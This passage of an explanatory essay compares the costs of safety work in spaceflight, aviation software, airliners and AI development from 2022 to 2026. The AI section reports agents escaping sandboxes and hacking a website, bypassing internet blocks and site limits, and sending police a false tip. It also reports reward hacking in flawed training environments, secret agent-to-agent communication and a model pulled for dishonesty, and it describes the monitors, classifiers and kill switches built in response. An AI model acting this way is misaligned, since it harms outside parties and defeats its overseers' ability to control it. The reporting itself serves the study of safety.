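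A low flight rate made each launch more expensive because most of the programme's costs stayed the same whether or not the Shuttle flew. If it costs $4 billion a year to keep the staff and launch site ready, eight flights a year cost $500 million each and four cost $1 billion each. *Shuttle programme lifetime cost* (Roger Pielke Jr. and Radford Byerly, 2011) puts the average cost at about $1.2 billion per launch between 1982 and 2010, in 2010 dollars. NASA launched 130 flights in those 29 years, so it spent an average of roughly $5.4 billion a year.

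At that rate, the 32 months after Challenger cost about $14 billion. Part of this paid for redesign and other useful work, but the total far exceeds the direct cost of recovering from either accident. The replacement orbiter, Endeavour, cost about $1.7 billion, and NASA spent about $1.4 billion on safety work before flying again after Columbia. As with half-built reactors, waiting for the changes probably cost more than making them.

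The Shuttle is not a simple case of negative learning. Its budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the 1990s while NASA kept flying it regularly, so the cost per flight fell. The board that investigated the Columbia accident thought the cuts and schedule pressure had weakened safety. Some of the apparent savings may therefore have come from cutting safety work.

The added safeguards probably made the Shuttle safer. NASA lost one orbiter in the first 25 flights and one in the next 110. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of losing no more than one orbiter in those 110 flights would have been only about 6%. The true risk before Challenger is very uncertain, though, because a single accident is so little evidence. In a 2011 risk analysis, NASA estimated that the chance of losing the crew was about 1 in 90 per flight on the last flights and about ten times as high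 on the first ones.

### Two capsules for the same job

In 2014 NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to build capsules that would replace the Shuttle in taking astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX's capsule is called Crew Dragon, and Boeing's is called Starliner. NASA set the same safety target for both, a chance of no more than 1 in 270 of losing the crew during a mission of about seven months. It paid fixed prices, so the companies had to cover most overruns themselves. The prices per seat in the table are 2019 estimates by NASA's inspector general.

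| | Crew Dragon | Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 2014 contract | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Estimated price per seat | $55 million | $90 million |
| First flight with astronauts | May 2020 | June 2024 |

On the first uncrewed test of Boeing's Starliner in December 2019, a software error set the capsule's clock wrong by 11 hours, and the capsule burned too much fuel to reach the International Space Station. Boeing had tested the software in sections instead of simulating the whole flight from launch to docking. It set aside $410 million, mainly to repeat the flight, which was presumably far more than the longer simulation would have cost. When Starliner first carried astronauts in 2024, thrusters failed and helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts returned months later in a Crew Dragon. Boeing has lost about $2 billion on the programme. In November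 2025 NASA reduced its firm order from six missions to four and decided that the next would carry only cargo.

In April 2019 a Crew Dragon capsule exploded on a test stand as SpaceX prepared to fire its escape engines, which would carry the crew away from a failing rocket. Propellant had leaked past a valve, and when the system was pressurized, the propellant destroyed the valve and started a fire. Like the loose plate at Fermi 1, the escape system was a safeguard that caused an accident. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that seal the line completely until they burst, and astronauts flew 13 months after the explosion.

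SpaceX had several advantages. It had flown cargo to the station in an earlier Dragon since 2012 and had launched its Falcon 9 rocket more than 80 times before putting people on it, so early faults appeared on flights without astronauts. The rocket had also been cheap to develop. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that SpaceX spent about $400 million on Falcon 9 and its smaller predecessor up to 2010. A NASA cost model predicted nearly $4 billion for Falcon 9 under the agency's usual methods, and $1.7 billion under more commercial ones. That early version did not carry people, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cost of crew safety, but it does show that much of the usual cost of a government rocket was avoidable.

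Shortly before the first crewed flight, NASA estimated the risk of losing a Crew Dragon crew at 1 in 276, about a third of the Shuttle's final risk. Under contracts signed in 2022, NASA pays SpaceX about $72 million a seat, 31% more than the 2019 estimate. Some of the increase is inflation, and with Starliner delayed, SpaceX had no American competitor, so NASA's price may be rising even if SpaceX's own costs are falling.

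### Eleven tests instead of 1,024

Airliner software goes through a very formal process, usually under the standard DO-178C. RTCA, an American organisation that writes aviation standards, published it in 2011, and regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. A company first works out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst possible result determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the company has to meet, such as checking that each requirement has a test. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work has to check it.

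| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with much more work for the crew or some injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The largest increase in objectives comes between levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires many more independent checks. At level C, tests have to run every statement in the program. At level B, they also have to make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

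For example, a program might raise the panels that slow an aircraft after landing only if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying weight. The decision has three conditions, so there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Armed? | Wheels spinning? | Weight on the gear? | Panels rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
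| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and second tests differ only in whether the pilot has armed the panels, the first and third only in the wheels, and the third and fourth only in the weight. The result changes within each pair.

A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024, and with twenty it is 21 instead of more than a million. If all ten conditions have to be true for the program to act, one test makes them all true and each of the other ten makes a different one false. The rule keeps the work manageable as programs grow, but 11 tests cover only about 1% of the combinations, so they could miss a fault that appears in just one of the others.

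The extra cost of writing software to a higher level is hard to estimate, because companies rarely write the same program twice to different levels, and most published estimates come from consultants who sell certification services. The number of objectives is a poor substitute for cost data, because one objective can take an afternoon and another several months. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a National Academies expert committee, makes the more general point that errors are far more expensive to correct late in development than at the start. The error in Starliner's clock is an example.

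Much of the cost of certifying software is also a one-off. If testing a program costs $100 million, it adds $100,000 to the price of each aircraft in a fleet of 1,000. Spread over four reactors of one design, the same sum would add $25 million to each. But changing the program means repeating some of the certification work, which gives manufacturers a reason to avoid changes.

### Safer flights at lower fares

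Commercial air travel is the strongest evidence that costs can fall while safety improves. Arnold Barnett of MIT measures its safety by passenger deaths per passenger boarding. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports the latest worldwide figures, by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra.

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
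| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying was about 39 times safer at the end of this period than at the beginning, and the risk roughly halved every decade. Barnett credits extensive training, the work of regulators and accident investigators, and technology such as collision-warning systems, but the study did not measure how much each contributed.

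The improvement is uneven. In the two groups of countries with the best safety records, the risk was about 1 in 80 million in 2018–22. In the rest of the world, it was about 36 times the risk in the best group. But an earlier study by Barnett, reported by MIT News, found that flying in the riskier countries had become safer than flying in the leading countries had been a few decades before.

The figures end in 2022, so they exclude 2025, which was a bad year. An airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January, killing 67 people, and an Air India jet crashed in Ahmedabad in June, killing 260.

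Fares fell over much the same period. After inflation, an American domestic trip cost about 50% less in 2025 than in 1979, according to *Industry Review*, a compilation of official data by the trade association Airlines for America. That comparison includes extra charges such as baggage fees, which matter because airlines now charge separately for things a ticket used to cover. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' official average fare, $428 in early 2026, excludes those charges.

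The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and competition pushed prices down. Airlines also filled more of their seats and bought jets that burned less fuel. Together, these changes outweighed any cost that safety requirements added. Fares might have fallen further without those requirements, so low fares do not prove that safety was cheap.

The cost trend also depends on whether cost is counted per aircraft or per trip. Augustine thought commercial aircraft prices were climbing in the same way as fighter prices. An airliner can become more expensive while a trip gets cheaper, if the plane carries more people, flies more hours a day and uses less fuel.

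Safety equipment on an airliner costs little per passenger, even when it is expensive for the manufacturer, because so many people share the cost. Suppose a new warning system adds $1 million to the price of an aircraft that carries 200,000 passengers a year for 20 years. It would add 25 cents to the cost of each trip, before interest and maintenance.

### Learning from a billion hours of flight

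In 1929 there were 51 fatal airline accidents, or about one for every million miles flown. John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, writes in *Book Review* that modern airlines would have more than 7,000 a year at that rate. His explanation for the improvement gives formal rules less credit than most accounts do.

Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that engineers could not have made the critical systems of airliners as reliable as they are by analysis alone. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate anything likely to go wrong in 10,000 hours. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they have to anticipate much rarer events, such as an unusual chemical reaction in a metal part or a strange combination of inputs to a computer. The critical systems of airliners fail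 less than once in a billion hours, and no test or calculation can cover everything that might happen in that time.

Instead, he argues, they learned from failures. Investigators studied crashes and near-crashes for faults that tests had missed, and manufacturers corrected them. This worked because new airliners closely resembled old ones. If a company had changed the materials and layout with every model, it would have learned much less from earlier crashes about the next aircraft. Manufacturers therefore delayed or gave up innovations that looked profitable.

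A fleet of 20,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate a billion hours in about 17 years. American reactors have run for roughly 39 million hours since Three Mile Island, which such a fleet would fly in eight months. Reactor designers also had fewer identical plants to learn from, especially in the United States. If Downer is right, the nuclear industry could not have copied the airlines' success just by adopting their rules.

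Concorde shows why a good record over few flights is weak evidence of safety. The supersonic airliner was very different from other jets, and airlines flew only 14 of them. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when one crashed near Paris. The fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so that single crash gave it a far higher fatal accident rate than ordinary airliners.

Some evidence suggests that large design changes can accompany better safety. From the late 1980s Airbus replaced the mechanical links between the pilot and the control surfaces with computers and wires, a large change to a critical system. Airbus's accident statistics show that jets with this system have had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the previous generation. The company has an interest in the result, and newer aircraft also have better warning systems, but major innovation clearly did not make flying more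 dangerous overall. Downer's account explains why change is risky better than it explains how manufacturers sometimes make large changes and still improve safety.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its competing A320 with more efficient engines, and airlines quickly ordered it in large numbers. In 2011 Boeing responded by deciding to put new engines on the 737, and called the result the 737 MAX. A new aircraft would probably have cost more than $10 billion and taken most of a decade.

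Certification rules made modifying the 737 more attractive. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can apply to amend its existing certificate, and many unchanged parts need only meet the older rules. Training mattered at least as much. If regulators treated the MAX as another 737, pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator time. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

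The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them higher and farther forward. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, so the controls did not feel the way federal rules require. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing let it move the tail farther and work at lower speeds. MCAS used data from one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air.

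In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down again and again, and the plane crashed into the sea. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the MAX around the world. It did not return to service in the United States until the end of 2020, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. (Both airlines come from countries in Barnett's worst group, so some of that group's higher risk came from an aircraft designed in the United States.)

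MCAS was in the aircraft to meet a safety requirement, and the software worked as specified, but the specification was wrong. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as "major", the middle of the five severity categories, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Tests under DO-178C can show that a program meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are right.

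The MAX also shows a weakness in Downer's advice to keep old designs. Boeing kept one, but added software that had almost no service experience. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but Downer points out that they can never define exactly what a light modification is. A company also gains more by describing a change as small when certifying a new design costs more.

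The cost of certification does not fully explain the crashes. Airbus faced similar incentives, put new engines on an old design at about the same time, and had no such accidents. Boeing could have used the second sensor already on the aircraft and still kept the old certificate. An expert committee for the US Department of Transportation (2020) did not think that certifying the MAX as a new type would have led to a different result, but it stressed that problems that are manageable separately can combine in unexpected ways.

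Other reviews were more critical. Among those described in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* is one by an international panel of aviation regulators, which found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had looked too much at individual changes and too little at their effect on the whole aircraft. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A National Academies committee later made 13 recommendations on the method behind such estimates. According to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*, the faults the committee found included poor training, as well as guidance that was hard for the public to obtain.

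A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about new safety-critical systems and changes to them, and requires the FAA to approve the company engineers who do certification work on its behalf. It also ordered long-term research on new dangers, including the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). In 2024 the FAA tightened its rules on hidden faults that could leave an aircraft one failure away from disaster, but the tighter rules apply mainly to new designs.

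One part of the law would have required costly changes to an old aircraft, the 737. After December 2022, new airliners needed a modern system for alerting pilots, which the 737 does not have. Two versions of the MAX had missed the deadline, and a different alerting system would have meant separate training for their pilots. Congress exempted both versions, on condition that Boeing add two other safety improvements and later retrofit them to MAXs already flying.

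In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. Downer found this more worrying than a subtle design fault, since fastening bolts is among the easiest parts of making a reliable aircraft. The FAA limited production to 38 MAXs a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. This safety requirement was expensive for Boeing because its factories and suppliers had prepared for higher output.

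The most general reform is still incomplete in 2026. The FAA requires manufacturers to run a *safety management system*, a formal process for finding hazards and checking that the company has dealt with them. Airlines have had to run one for years, but existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to fully implement theirs.

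## What AI safety measures have cost, 2022 to 2026

Companies that build AI systems have also added safeguards as they learned how their products can fail. The two-factor model is easier to apply to these companies if two things are tracked separately. The first is the burden each safeguard imposes, such as extra computing, less accurate answers or wrongly refused requests. The second is the number of safeguards, tests and approvals a company requires before it trains or releases a model. Since 2022, the burden of at least one important safeguard has fallen sharply, while the amount of required safety work has grown, especially in 2026.

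### The alignment tax

A chatbot starts as a *language model*, a program that learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next word. This first stage, *pretraining*, gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. *Alignment* is the further work of making a model behave as people intend, and researchers call any ability it loses in the process the *alignment tax*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of this tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021.

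A well-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI paid people to write good answers and rank the model's answers, then trained GPT-3 to give answers like those they ranked highly. People preferred the new model's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into this later training reversed much of the decline.

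Alignment also needed little computing. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day). The two main alignment stages took 4.9 and 60, or about 1.8% extra, not counting the wages of the people who ranked the answers. "Tax" is a slightly odd word for this, because much of the work made the product better as well as safer. People preferred a small aligned model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

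### A filter at a thirtieth of the cost

Alignment doesn't stop every harmful answer, so companies also put filters around their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses *classifiers*, programs that read a conversation and stop the reply if it would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the early 2025 version needed 23.7% more computing than the unprotected model. It also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000, though Anthropic acknowledged that this difference was not statistically significant.

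Anthropic puts the extra computing for the 2026 version at about 1%. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives it only as 3.5% of the extra computing the old version needed. If the old version added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure.

The path from one to the other was not a steady decline:

| System | Extra computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
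|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and replies together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final 2026 system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers had found ways around the older system, so the first change was to judge each reply together with the question that led to it. This required a larger classifier and made the filter 50% more expensive, and here, as at reactors, learning more about safety added work.

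The savings came from checking most conversations cheaply. In the third system, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one, which costs three times as much to run. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1, the pair costs 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43. The final system replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already calculated while writing its reply. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous cost. Newer models and more efficient software provided the rest of the savings.

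The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier rate is used. Cunningham and colleagues report a new rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic. That is almost 90% below the 0.38% reported in 2025, the comparison they make, but only about a third below the 0.073% that their own table gives for the older system. All of these rates include refusals of requests that were dangerous, so they don't measure how many refusals were mistakes.

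The evidence that the new system is safer is also weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. The fall in computing cost is too large to be due to chance, but the safety result could be. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

However, it is not a learning curve in Wright's sense, because most of the savings came from new designs rather than repetition. Cunningham and colleagues also do not report how many conversations the classifiers have screened, so nobody can calculate a learning rate from their figures.

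OpenAI's newer monitoring system costs much more. It checks whether AI *agents*, models that carry out tasks on a computer, are stealing data, breaking into other systems or getting around safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the cost of the *inference* (running of models) that it monitors. Like Anthropic's filter, it starts with a cheap check of the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more expensive checks. But these later checks cover a long series of actions, which takes more work than judging a reply.

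eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a 20% increase in computing during development, which probably overstates it. If monitored inference made up 40% of a company's computing, for example, the total would rise by 8%. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

A company that ran both safeguards on the same work would pay about 21% extra, nearly as much as the 2025 classifiers cost alone. This shows how a developer can make one safeguard almost free and still spend about as much on safety as before. The example is artificial, because the figures come from different companies and the safeguards cover different kinds of work.

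### Safety training and reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to work through a problem step by step before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined the effects of later safety training on these *reasoning models*. Learning to reason had made the models more willing to give harmful answers. Training them on examples of refusals made them safer again but worse at reasoning. Accuracy fell by 15.16 percentage points for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and by 14.64 points for a model called LIMO.

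The researchers also tried safety examples written by a related DeepSeek model, expecting them to disturb the DeepSeek model less. Harmful answers fell less in the DeepSeek model than in other models given the same examples, so the researchers concluded that the trade-off remained.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. If a model solves 70% of a set of problems before the training and 55% after, the tax is 15 percentage points.

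The starting point also affects the result in *Safety Tax*, which begins its comparison after reasoning training has damaged the model's safety. Part of the 15-point loss therefore comes from repairing that damage, and a developer who taught reasoning and safety together might lose less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes other ways to reduce the loss, including leaving unchanged the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning and using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. The method in *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check.

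These methods help, but an earlier review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that a slight loss usually remained. The 15-point figure is not a reliable estimate for the leading commercial models, because researchers can only run such experiments on models they can retrain, and the simple lists of refusals in *Safety Tax* are much cruder than a large developer's methods.

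### Longer reports

The amount of required safety work is harder to measure than the cost of a filter. The documents that developers publish give a rough guide. A *system card* describes the tests a company ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, a check for signs that the models might deceive people or pursue goals of their own. Anthropic also began to write separate risk reports, and in the pilot it argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the length of a later risk report.

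OpenAI (2023) set out its first rules for handling catastrophic risks in its Preparedness Framework, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a revision. OpenAI (2026) added a second framework to explain how it meets its legal duties. The table also includes OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, from *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and an agreement described in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

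| Date | Document or duty | Length or main change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Limits on training or releasing a model, depending on risk |
| April 2025 | Revised framework (OpenAI) | Stronger safeguards, but only two risk levels |
| May 2025 | System card for Claude 4 (Anthropic) | About 120 pages, nearly three times its predecessor |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Risk assessment for the most capable models |
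| 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage risk (Anthropic) | At least 69 pages |
| January 2026 | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act takes effect | Large developers must publish a safety framework |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | A second framework, for Californian and EU law |
| August 2026 | Risk report from Anthropic (The Next Web) | 186 pages |
| September 2026 | Guidelines for safety cases (OpenAI) | Structured safety documents for frontier training runs |
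| September 2026 | White House Accord (Center for AI Safety) | Four voluntary commitments by six companies |

Page counts are a poor measure of cost, though. A language model can draft a page in seconds, while a one-sentence ban on internet access during training can take months of engineering to implement. In August 2026 Anthropic used its 186-page report to argue that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models. OpenAI announced a two-week pause that month in a much shorter document. The 69-page and 186-page documents also differ in scope, so the growth in length may partly reflect a wider range of risks.

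Counting evaluations would not be much better, because a single evaluation can be anything from a short list of multiple-choice questions to thousands of agent runs, and companies have no common way of counting them. Counts of nuclear regulatory guides had the same weakness.

New documents do not always add work. The Center for AI Safety judged that the White House commitments did not go much further than the companies' earlier promises. A company may also write a framework only to comply with a law. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one for California alongside its existing policy.

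### From incidents to rules

Some of the new requirements in 2026 came from faults developers found in their own training. Agents learn from practice tasks called *environments*, which reward them for success. If a task has a flaw, an agent may learn to earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training on one model in February after noticing signs of such cheating.

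By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Staff had to repair and recertify each of these before returning it to training, a delay to finished work like that in a nuclear retrofit.

Some evidence suggests that the checks were worth making. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments and put it in simulated tests, where it tried to break out and attack other systems. None of the company's public models that took the same tests behaved as badly. The experiment exaggerates the danger, since a normal training run would contain a much smaller share of flawed tasks, but it suggests that flawed environments can make a model more dangerous.

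More requirements followed a series of incidents that began to come to light in July. OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computer system, and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research systems. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. New rules required stronger isolation for any model-written code, and monitoring of all training and tests in which the company's more capable models used tools.

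OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that type was still on hold in August.

One of the August rules resulted from a test rather than an accident. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework had already called for safeguards during the development of models at that level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

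One company's failure also led to new rules at another. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July, the first day of the search, Anthropic found that Claude might have reached the open internet during a test, and it stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. An outside partner had mistakenly left a connection open while telling Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude gained access to real computer systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company eventually searched 481 million records.

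Anthropic now asks partners that run such tests to do more work before each one. They should check that the sandbox has no internet connection and have the model try to escape it under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task is possible, because agents often look for workarounds when it isn't. During the test, an automatic monitor should stop any run that goes outside its limits.

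### The September escape

On 20 September another OpenAI model got past an internet block through a mistake in the network settings. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused frontier training until 1 October.

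According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the barriers during the pause, using hundreds of billions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no easy way to reach the internet undetected. They did find ways to break out of one layer of isolation and communicate secretly with one another. Each discovery led to another repair or check, and OpenAI has since permanently reserved computing power for such attacks.

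OpenAI had also removed live internet access from frontier training, so it had to build a substitute. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved web pages where agents now practise. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation, so the main cost is probably building and updating the copy. Agents that have to work on the real web may also learn less from saved pages, but OpenAI has not published a comparison.

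In response to the failed shutdown, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job must get permission from Control Room before a model produces more output. Once someone orders a stop, the job can continue for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every job, including harmless research.

A dangerous run could continue for about an hour before the 35 seconds begin. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work.

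Any research job that uses agents now also needs an approved safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. The approved documents may therefore be less thorough than the name suggests, but staff still have to write and review them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that requirements like these slow the company's releases.

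The pauses in August and September lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. That is an upper limit on the training time OpenAI lost to them in 2026, because each pause stopped only some of the work. Other projects, however, waited longer for new security measures.

A test can also lead a company to cancel a release. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest about its actions than the previous model and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model, so the cancellation did not waste all of the computing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal one about a product that would not have been good for users, in which case some of the cost was ordinary quality control.

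In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites, including government ones. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case in which Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic suspended access even though it thought the effects were minimal. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it dropped some public tests or moved them offline.

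The ban also covers evaluations that had caused no trouble. This was probably sensible while Anthropic was still finding new cases, but it also hurts safety in one way, because a company learns less about how its agents behave on the real web. In tests, Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every incident it had found. It plans to keep the ban until it is satisfied that the safeguards are reliable, since blocking known cases does not prove that the tools would catch new ones.

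### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

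The delay came after several months of incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere, but it was a precaution against problems that a more capable model might cause. It therefore belongs in a different category from the internet bans.

The delay mostly hurts a company's position against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. The direct cost is probably lower than for a pause in the middle of training, because no half-trained model sits idle and the company can use its chips for other work. For the same reason, delaying a reactor cost less before construction than during it.

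Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much the announcement means. Outsiders did not know the original date and will not see the new one, so they have only Anthropic's word that it moved. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model against theft. Misleading investors can have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay.

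Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

### Requirements that shrank or moved

Some changes since 2022 have not added safety work. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its framework to two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical", and moved the risk of political persuasion to other policies. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and retired much of the detailed guidance. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes the new version as organised around core values and human oversight. The retired guidance was largely about style, so this is only weak evidence that safety requirements have shrunk. A model that relies on judgement instead of detailed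 instructions may also need more testing.

The European Union has postponed its AI Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. Companies will still have to do the work later unless the EU changes the rules again. These rules depend mainly on how a company uses an AI system, and postponing them does not remove the separate duties for developers of the most capable models.

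Safety testing is the clearest example of less work, or at least faster work. In 2025 The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised a Financial Times report that testers had days to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed much of the speedup to automated tests. People involved in the testing said that it had become less thorough and that they lacked resources.

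In the two-factor model, if automation lets a company run the same tests in less time, production knowledge has lowered the cost of each piece of safety work. If testers skip some tests, the company saves money by doing less safety work. Both probably happened, but the number of days is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Automation has since spread to other safety work, including alignment research and mathematical proofs that software is secure. But OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that faster testing does not always lead to faster releases.

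### What the companies have not priced

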